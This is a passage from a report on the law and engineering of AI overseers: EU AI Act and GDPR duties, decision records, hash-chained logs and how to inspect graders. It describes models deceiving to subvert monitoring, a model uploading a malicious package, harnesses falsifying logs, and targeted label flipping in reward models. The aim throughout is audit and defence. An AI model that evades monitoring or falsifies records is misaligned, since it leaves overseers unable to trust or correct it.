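| | Gatekeeper for a coding agent | Monitor whose flag closes an account | Overseer of a hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if it influences who is selected |
| Personal data? | Often, in prompts and files | Yes | Yes |
| Significant effect on a person? | Rarely | Yes, if the person depends on the account | Yes |
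| Main duties today | General GDPR duties | Also explanation and appeal, if no human really decides | Also explanation and appeal, if no human really decides |
| Added from 2 December 2027 | None | None | The AI Act's high-risk duties |

A team lost several days of work when the *gatekeeper* allowed the branch deletion, but the gatekeeper made no decision about any of the team's members. Neither law entitles a developer to the reason for an ordinary approval or block. That could change if an employer used the list of blocked commands to rate its developers, because Annex III covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

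Whether Article 22 applies to the *monitor* depends on how much the customer loses and how the company makes the decision. Losing a week-old free account is a nuisance, but a freelancer may lose both their tools and their stored work. If staff read the conversation and can reject the flag, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, may still apply. It requires hosting services to explain why they suspend an account and whether they used automated means, but it is not settled which AI services count as hosting.

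Suppose the *hiring overseer* checks each rejection an agent proposes and can send it back. Both systems then influence who gets an interview, so under the draft guidelines they form a single high-risk system. The exemption doesn't apply because together they profile applicants. An overseer that only scanned the agent's attachments for malware could more plausibly be treated as a separate system. An employer in New York City would also have to consider the city's law on bias audits for hiring tools.

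### What a high-risk overseer has to provide

Six articles of the AI Act bear directly on transparency.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically records events throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it operates |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions let deployers interpret the output, and cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and how to collect the logs |
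| 14 | Provider | The design lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | It assigns competent people to oversight, keeps its own logs for at least six months, and tells people when an Annex III system helps decide about them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, it explains the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

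Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so an employer cannot satisfy it by putting an AI overseer in charge of a hiring agent. These people must be able to overrule both systems, which must be designed to help them stay aware of their tendency to trust automated output. A permission prompt alone would meet that design requirement poorly, judging by Anthropic's experiment in which 86 percent of testers let a dangerous command through.

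The Act requires logging, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that it prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the architecture open. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. In May 2026, Data Protection Report counted three draft standards open for public enquiry, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, with most of the others still in preparation. Separate drafts cover logging. Until the EU recognises one of them, a provider has to decide for itself which events to log so that a hiring overseer's decisions are traceable, and defend that choice to a regulator.

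### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities were among the main reasons for delaying them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It left the wording of all six articles in the table unchanged.

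Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI overseers may not keep this exemption for long. Auto mode, for example, got a new underlying model within eight months. Providers of high-risk overseers will have to judge which such changes are significant.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amendment's new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the other five articles in the table, and Article 86 is in a later chapter.

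Article 86 probably gives rejected applicants little they can enforce before December 2027. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft guidelines confirm the postponement to December 2027 of Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists hiring, and that legislators would have deferred Article 86 by name if they had wanted to. But the exemption for existing systems weakens that argument. It frees their operators from everything in the Act except its prohibitions until the systems change significantly after the start date, and every hiring system in use today was on the market before that date.

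Even then, Article 86 will apply only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke, a legal researcher at the Technical University of Munich, argues that the GDPR now grants most of that right. He thinks Article 86 is still useful for explaining the AI system's role, including how several AI systems interacted. That would help the rejected applicant find out whether the hiring agent or its overseer had turned them down. Article 86 also lacks the word "solely", so it can cover decisions that a human made based on an AI system's output.

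### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the leading case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman, identified only as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

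An Austrian court ruled that this was not the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this in a Vienna court. The court's expert recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, the values assigned to CK and a year of other people's scores for comparison. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required.

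In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision.

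The company does not have to disclose the full algorithm. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the duty, since few people could understand either. The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the monitor that closes accounts, the company might tell a customer that the account would have stayed open without two particular messages.

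The word "actually" matters for AI overseers because a rationale that a model writes after its verdict may be as misleading as the account CK received. That account described equal weighting, which did not match the result the phone company had used, and the CJEU held that the agency had to explain the difference. Sending the customer a rationale that does not reflect how the monitor reached its flag would not meet the standard.

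#### Trade secrets and the power to contest

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting access may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data.

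*Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* argues that the judgment strengthens people's right to an explanation but makes it harder for them to assess an AI system independently, because it rules out in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure.

The criticism is more persuasive about evidence than about formulas. Few customers could use a monitor's weights. A sample of similar cases, like the list of scores the Vienna expert wanted, would be more useful because it could reveal that the company had treated them differently. Under the judgment, the company can withhold such a list from the customer until an authority or court has examined it, and someone who has lost a €10 contract might not take the matter that far.

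If a decision was allowed because a contract required it or the person had consented, Article 22 guarantees human intervention and a chance to express one's view and contest the decision. But it does not specify who hears the challenge, what evidence that person must consider or what standard they apply. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) cites researchers who call the right to contest "barely articulated". A company could route the appeal to the employee who confirmed the flag.

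Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to its Article 22 in a separate bill. One change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Anyone who plans to rely on Article 22 should check the bill's current status.

### Notice and appeal: the ChatGPT router

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a model other than the one the user had chosen. An automated router assessed each message. If it detected a sensitive or emotional topic, it could send the message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle such topics with more care. The router was an overseer in this report's sense because it decided whether the chosen model was allowed to answer.

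In early September, OpenAI announced that it would soon route conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different model. It did not clearly tell users when it switched models. Some paying subscribers who had selected the older GPT-4o noticed that the answers had changed and worked out why. In late September, Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, confirmed in posts on X that the switching happened message by message and said that users could find out which model was active by asking.

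This arrangement put the burden on users who had no reason to suspect a switch. A short notice beside the answer, naming the model and the general reason for the switch, would have removed that burden. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since a notice might upset someone in distress, and one that identified the exact trigger could help people evade the router. Neither concern rules out telling users that a switch has happened.

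The right form of appeal depends on what is at stake. For a single chat message, a button that restores the chosen model or a quick way to report a mistake would be more useful than a human review that takes two days. When a monitor closes an account, the customer needs a person who did not take part in the decision, has seen the relevant messages and can reopen the account.

European law would probably not have required OpenAI to do more about each switch. The AI Act's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model is answering. Companies must also tell people about emotion recognition, but the Act defines that as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the router worked from text. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to apply either, since switching models for one message seldom has a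 significant effect.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, recommends that deployers of high-risk systems explain significant decisions without being asked, and give written reasons within a fixed time if they refuse a request. It also wants explanations to be detailed enough to support a complaint to a regulator. These are proposals for guidelines on Article 86, and they would not apply to a router outside the high-risk category.

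### Frontier-AI laws in the United States

American laws on the most capable models aim instead to prevent catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines by thresholds such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

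SB 53 comes closer to regulating overseers than either European law. The framework it requires must address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight mechanisms. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

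That threshold is high enough that Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package would probably not count as deception under SB 53 if the model mistakenly believed it was in a simulation. The law also does not require developers to record individual overseer decisions or explain them to anyone they affect.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its duties are modelled largely on California's, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

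Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such liability would give companies a reason to keep records of what their gatekeepers approved.

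### How much remains uncovered

The European rules on explanation and appeal leave most decisions about AI agents uncovered. They give rights only to natural persons affected by a decision, so a company whose agent is blocked has no rights under them. No single score from a training grader significantly affects an identifiable person, so the rules don't cover those scores either.

Safety-component rules can cover a gatekeeper whose failure would damage property, even if it never makes a decision about a person. SB 53 applies to the oversight of a frontier model before anyone has been harmed, and the AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage risks. However, these rules address a company's overall risk management and seldom entitle anyone to the record of a particular decision.

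Nobody has counted how many overseer decisions existing laws cover. Most are probably not covered, because coding gatekeepers and training graders make so many routine decisions, but the covered minority includes some of the decisions that matter most to the people concerned. The team that lost its branch is not covered, so its right to see the gatekeeper's record would depend on its contract with the vendor, unless an approval happened to involve a team member's personal data.

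## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

A contractual right to the gatekeeper's record of the branch deletion would be of little use to the team if the record contained only a time and the word "allowed". What a record needs to contain depends on what somebody will later have to establish from it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out what an auditor must be able to conclude about an AI agent's action, then derive the evidence that each part of the conclusion requires.

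### The five parts of an audit verdict

Their example is an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues write an auditor's verdict on such an action as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection the record has against alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the system and has its own metrics.

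| Part | Property it depends on | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Context (c) | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Compliance (ν) | Policy checkability | Share of rules an auditor can decide from the log; delay between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
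| Responsibility (r) | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of the recovered chain |
| Protection (σ) | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the log |

A log can lack any one of these properties and still have the others. If it lists every database call but leaves out the queries, it covers all the actions, but nobody can reconstruct any of them. A log can also lack context. Suppose the office agent first tried to send a different email, triggered a policy check, changed the text and got a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

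Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its log reaches a set threshold on the main metrics. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so each company has to choose its own. They also limit the framework to rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The framework does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule requires a judgement about meaning.

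An auditor can conclude that a rule was kept, that it was broken, or that it is undecidable. A rule is undecidable if the log's record of the relevant steps lacks any field needed to check it, however many events the log holds.

Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice because many rules rely on the same field. Suppose a company has ten rules for its gatekeeper, and four concern human approval: a person must approve certain deletions, the approver must not be the requester, the approval must come before the deletion, and it must cover only one attempt. If the log omits approvals, all four rules become undecidable, and the share of decidable rules falls from 100 to 60 percent.

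### What to record about each decision

The framework deals with agents that act on the world. What an overseer does is decide about another system's action, and an auditor who wants to reconstruct that decision needs a decision record with these fields:

- the version of the model and of its prompt
- the exact input the overseer received
- the score and the threshold in force, if the overseer uses them
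- the stage at which it decided
- the rationale, if it gave one
- the decision
- any human approval, including who gave it, when and for which command
- the outcome, meaning whether the action ran and what it changed
- identifiers that link the decision to the task, to earlier attempts and to any subagent

Users can change parts of auto mode's prompt, so a template number is not enough to record which prompt was in force. The operator also has to store the wording and who changed it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that approvals and waivers should be separate log entries, with their reasons. They describe a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model and prompt were live that day, which settings controlled the answers and who approved the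 release. In many companies, investigators would have to piece this together from configuration files, experiment trackers and emails.

The exact input is often much smaller than the whole session. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's own messages, so an auditor given the full transcript might wrongly assume that the classifier had read the agent's justification. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer in Codex instead receives a compact transcript that includes tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts with read-only checks. The results of those checks also belong in the record, because the files may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

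A risk score is hard to interpret without the threshold that applied at the time. A monitor that gives a conversation a score of 0.85 should flag it under a threshold of 0.80 but not under one of 0.90, and an operator may have used both in the same month. Recording which stage made the decision helps an auditor interpret empty fields. An empty rationale is normal when auto mode's first stage clears a command, but after a second-stage decision it means that part of the record has been lost. The decision field also needs a value for "no usable answer", since a timeout is not evidence that an action was dangerous.

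Current products record some of this. Claude Code can send a stream of events to a company's own logging system if an administrator enables this. Anthropic's documentation lists an event for each permission decision, with the verdict and its source. But one source label, "config", covers project settings, administrators' policies, developers' own rules, the permission mode in force and several other possibilities. The event does not identify which one applied, so an investigator could not use it to establish who had cleared the branch deletion. Claude Code also leaves the text of prompts and commands out of these events by default.

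OpenAI (2026) describes how its security staff use similar logs from Codex. Security software on an employee's computer can report that a process started or a file changed. The Codex logs also include the original request, the approval decisions and the tool results, which help the staff distinguish an honest mistake from an attack.

### A blocked deletion, a retry and an approval

A fictional company has this rule: "If the gatekeeper holds a deletion for human review, the deletion may run only after a signed-in person has approved that exact command." A developer asks the agent to clean up old branches. The gatekeeper blocks the first command. The agent retries with a narrower one, and the gatekeeper holds it until a person decides.

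| Field | First attempt | Retry |
|---|---|---|
| Task and time | Task 88, 14:02:10 | Task 88, 14:03:05 |
| Model and prompt | Model 5.0, prompt 31 | Model 5.0, prompt 31 |
| Input | The request, and a command to delete every shared branch whose name starts with "old" | The request, both commands and the first verdict |
| Score and thresholds | 0.94 (hold at 0.50, block at 0.80) | 0.71 (hold at 0.50, block at 0.80) |
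| Stage | Second | Second |
| Rationale | The request does not mention shared branches | The 12 branches are named, but other people use the server |
| Decision | Block | Hold for a person |
| Human approval | None | Ines Duarte, 14:07:40, this exact command, once |
| Outcome | Did not run | Ran at 14:07:41 and deleted 12 branches |

With this record, an auditor can conclude that the company kept its rule, because a signed-in person approved the exact command one second before it ran.

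If the row for human approval is deleted, the auditor can still see that the gatekeeper held a command and that the command ran four and a half minutes later. Duarte may have approved it, or she may have been away from her desk when the hold expired and a software fault let the command through. The remaining fields are the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell whether the rule was kept or broken, and can only report that it is undecidable and name the missing field. More detail in the other fields would not help. Even a longer rationale could not show whether Duarte approved the command, because the gatekeeper wrote its rationale before anyone could have done so.

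A missing field is different from one that contains "none". If the retry's approval field contained "none" and the auditor had good reason to trust the log, the auditor could conclude that the company had broken its rule. Gatekeepers should therefore write "none" rather than omit the field. Nian and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity for whole phases of a run. If a log has no review phase, it may be that no review took place or that nobody recorded it. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

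A recorded approval can also be weak evidence that a firm followed its policy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up to *Auditable Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that promises that "a person approves every external email". The firm's policy requires a separate permissions server to issue an approval for the specific recipient and attachment. The agent sends one email after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server's log has no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao and colleagues class that email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

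Codex comes close to this standard in one respect. After a denial, a user can approve the exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again. A vaguer approval, such as "yes, go ahead with the cleanup", would leave its scope unclear to an auditor. Even a precise approval shows only that someone using Duarte's account agreed to the command, not whether she understood the consequences.

A general claim is much easier to refute than to support. One unapproved deletion disproves the claim that "a person approves every held deletion". To show that the claim is true, the auditor needs evidence that the log includes every deletion, which the log cannot supply by itself.

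### How a tamper-evident log works

So far, the auditor has assumed that nobody edited the record after the event. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It relies on a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different hash. Finding two texts with the same hash should be infeasible.

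In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts. The deletion would produce three entries like those below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
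| 1 | First command blocked | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Retry held for a person | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Duarte approves, command runs | b940 | 25fa |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Retry allowed" to hide that the command needed approval. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets 61d8, which does not match the stored b940. If the forger replaces b940 with 61d8, entry 2 is consistent again, but entry 3 still contains b940 as its previous hash. The verification tool in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break. It also numbers the entries so that a gap in the middle is obvious.

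A forger who can write to the whole log can recalculate entry 3 as well, and the new chain will pass every check. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain. Detecting either change requires someone else to hold a copy of the latest hash. If an outside party has stored 25fa, the forger can't produce an altered chain that ends with that value. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a system for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval, the more recent history someone could destroy without immediate detection. A high-risk deployment may therefore deposit the hash after every privileged action.

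A *digital signature* adds proof of origin. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. Nian and colleagues combine these techniques into four levels of integrity:

- Level 0: no protection, so anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- Level 1: append-only storage, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
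- Level 2: a hash chain.
- Level 3: signed entries or batches, which a third party can verify without relying on the original system.

The scale does not account for who holds the signing key and the copies of the log. If the operator has the key and the only copy, it can rewrite a level 3 log and sign it again. A hash stored outside the operator's control before the rewrite would expose the change. Timing also matters, because a signature added in June cannot show that nobody changed the log in May.

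### Why the log needs a second writer

Even a perfect hash chain shows only that nobody changed an entry after it entered the log. The entry may have been false when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the log kept by Aider's *harness*, the software that runs the agent's tools and passes messages to and from its model. They made the harness falsify its log during 28 runs. In 14, it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

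Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. Another coding agent, SWE-agent, rejects any model reply that requests several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, yet the logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in each of them.

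Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. The AI model that best distinguished altered from clean logs flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the clean ones.

A second log, kept outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues used a separate program to record the messages between the harness and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. They then compared the two logs to find events the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the outside log, and entries it had added or rewritten, which appeared only in its own. In a test for which they fixed the comparison rules in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and produced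 no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

The outside log has to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed software test to the model as passed, so the outside record of messages also contained the false result. The record of processes revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the software test failed, because the operating system had reported it. These experiments used five harnesses and short programming tasks, so the detection rates may not carry over to long-running agents or other kinds of work.

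Neither the overseer nor the governed system should be able to write to the only copy of the log. A governed system with that access could erase a violation or, like SWE-agent, omit part of the record because of a design flaw. An overseer's log is its own account of its conduct, and it will omit any decision the overseer failed to make. If the overseer and the governed system are versions of one model, they may share the same faults. The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation turned up false records, which shows that the problem also occurs outside experiments. By default, Codex keeps its review transcripts in a folder on the user's computer, where the agent also works, so a company that wants to rely on them should send a copy elsewhere.

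For branch deletions, much of the second log may already exist. The gatekeeper can send its decisions to storage that accepts new entries but no changes. The company's sign-in system can record Duarte's approval, and the server that holds the code can record which account deleted which branch. An auditor can then compare these records. If the server shows a deletion with no matching decision, either the command bypassed the gatekeeper or the gatekeeper's log is incomplete. If a decision record lists a deletion that the server never carried out, either the record is false or the command failed.

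All three systems still belong to the company, which could alter them together. Dai and colleagues checked their own outside log against the model provider's copies, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. A company that rents its overseer's model could ask the provider to keep such copies, though they would cover only what passed through the model.

### Evidence from *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results. For the first, they ran a code scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects to find out how far current agents are from being auditable. They reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are only a proxy for auditability, because the scanner looked for security flaws. They argue that a system with unsafe tools and weak authentication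 is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

Raw counts from this scanner may also include many false positives. In a separate scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic triage classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw grants the flagged privileges on purpose. In the six-project scan, only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier.

Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. The slowest one percent took more than 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis's checks are much simpler than a language model's judgement, so these timings show that recording is fast but do not represent the full delay an AI gatekeeper would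 add. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

The third set concerns what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues hid a statistical signal in the text that each of four to six cooperating agents produced. From the final text alone, an auditor with the key could attribute about 82 to 87 percent of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, the figure fell to between 21 and 24 percent, while other methods reached at most about 4 percent. The technique can help establish which agent wrote a passage but not whether anyone approved a deletion, and it works only if the operator set it up beforehand.

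Members of the same research group developed all three tools, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Some support comes from outside the group: Dai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about unprotected logs by a different method, and *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds tool checks into an operating system, measured 0.73 microseconds for writing one hash-chained entry. The evidence that logging takes little time is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that such logs help auditors reach better verdicts is weaker, because none of these studies tested this on real incidents.

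### Storage, privacy and retention

Storage is a bigger problem than delay. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the costs would be impractical for a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of its agents. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-stakes uses. They note that network security teams log only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand.

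Sampling is suitable for estimating error rates but not for investigating a particular incident. If a company kept one decision in a thousand, it would almost certainly have no record of the deletion that set a team back several days. Gatekeepers don't need to discard so many records, because they review only a fraction of what an agent does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which an agent took 10,000 actions, of which Codex's reviewer examined 720 and denied seven.

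To save space, a company could keep a short record of every review and the complete input for every action that deletes data or sends it outside the company, whatever the verdict. Keeping full records only of the seven denials would be a mistake, because any harmful action that the reviewer let through is among the 713 approvals.

Duplication accounts for much of the remaining storage space. A reviewer usually receives the conversation so far, which grows with each step. If a session has 100 reviews and each adds one page, storing the full input every time takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages. Storing each new page once, with a list of the pages used in each review, takes 100 pages plus the lists. Dai and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their outside log needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked but took 2.78 times, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file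 at every step and the outside log kept each version.

Full inputs also contain personal data, passwords and business secrets. Leaving out prompts and commands, as Claude Code does, protects users but removes the evidence an auditor needs to judge a decision. *Mandato* (2026), another system for authorising agents' actions, replaces sensitive values in the log with their hashes. In a dispute, someone who still has the original value can reveal it, and the auditor can check that it matches the hash. An attacker can recover a hashed phone number by trying every possible number, so the software should add a secret random value before hashing. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields and restricting access by role.

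Deleting an old entry would break a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and calculates each entry's hash from a digest of that content. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain remains valid, so an auditor can still verify, for example, that the gatekeeper allowed a command at 14:07, but can no longer judge whether it should have, because the input is gone. Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

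Reviewers can properly assess a decision only while its full input is kept. A team may not notice a deleted branch until it returns to an old project months later, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. One reasonable compromise is to keep the inputs of ordinary reviews for 90 days and those of destructive actions for a year, and to suspend erasure of related records as soon as someone reports an incident. If the system is high-risk under the AI Act, its logs would have to be kept for at least six months, whatever the action. The company should also check how long its vendor will keep the overseer's model available, because nobody can rerun a decision on a withdrawn model.

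## Inspecting the overseer's rules, training and internal workings

An investigator can repeat an overseer's decision with a stored input and a working copy of the model. To find out why the overseer decides as it does, the investigator needs to examine its written policy, its thresholds and exceptions, the examples it learned from and the activity inside the model. An investigator can read the policy in an afternoon, but studying internal activity requires specialist staff and white-box access, which outside auditors often lack.

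### The written policy

Auto mode's rules are written in plain English, and Anthropic advises users to write their own entries the way they would describe their systems to a new engineer. An inspector can read the rules to learn what the operator meant to block and where there are gaps. For example, the classifier by default treats a server as sensitive if its name contains "prod" or "production". A company that names its live servers after planets gets little protection from this default until it lists them.

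The inspector needs to see the rules in force on the user's machine, which may differ from the published defaults. If users write their own list of soft rules without a marker that keeps the built-in ones, their list replaces all the built-in soft rules, including those on production deployments and overwriting shared code. The inspector could see that these rules are missing by running the command that prints the rules in force.

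The text of a rule does not show how the model applies it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, explicitly instructed judges (models that score or compare answers) to ignore the length and order of the answers. Across six judges and four benchmarks, agreement with human labels rose only from 57 to 62 percent. A small classifier that used the same judges' internal activity reached 68 percent, so some of the errors that remained after the instruction were avoidable.

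### Thresholds and exceptions

The method for choosing a threshold shows, better than the number itself, which mistakes the operator would rather make. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

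A false alarm on ordinary traffic therefore counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is defensible because attacks are rare and even a low false-alarm rate would affect many users. But it is a policy choice, and people outside the engineering team can dispute it only if they can see the weighting. If they saw only a threshold of 0.8, they could not work out the priorities behind it or how many attacks get through.

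Exceptions are harder to inspect because they interact. In auto mode, a developer's exception can override a soft rule that an administrator wrote for the whole company. A permission rule that lets one script bypass the classifier may also let through a destructive option that the rule's author did not foresee. An inspector who reads only the classifier's policy will miss these commands. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

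### Training examples and their labels

Many graders are *reward models*, which learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has labeled the better one. If a reward model has no written policy, these labels are the best available evidence of what its builders trained it to reward.

One quick test of a grader's training labels is to see how well a trivial rule predicts them. Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted a rule that looked only at answer length. It matched the human label 96 percent of the time on the benchmark RewardBench 2, but only 52 percent on JudgeBench, where guessing would get 50 percent. A grader trained on labels like those in RewardBench 2 could score well without learning anything about quality.

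Inspectors can also look for wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 1,013 of the 28,264 human-labelled examples in the HelpSteer dataset, or 3.6 percent. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to find pairs in which the rejected answer scores higher. Such flags still need review, because the reward model may be wrong rather than the label. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one AI arbitrator confirmed 191 errors in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. At least two of three arbitrators agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on 38.

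The share of wrong labels in training data alone is a poor guide to the damage they do. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and tested the effect of reversing 5 percent of the labels. Reversing labels at random lowered the larger model's safety score only from 94.9 to 93.9. Reversing the labels on the pairs most informative about safety lowered it to 75.1, while the score for ordinary chat rose slightly. A random sample of labels would show the same error rate in both cases, and a general quality test would miss the sabotage. Inspectors therefore need to sample safety-related pairs separately.

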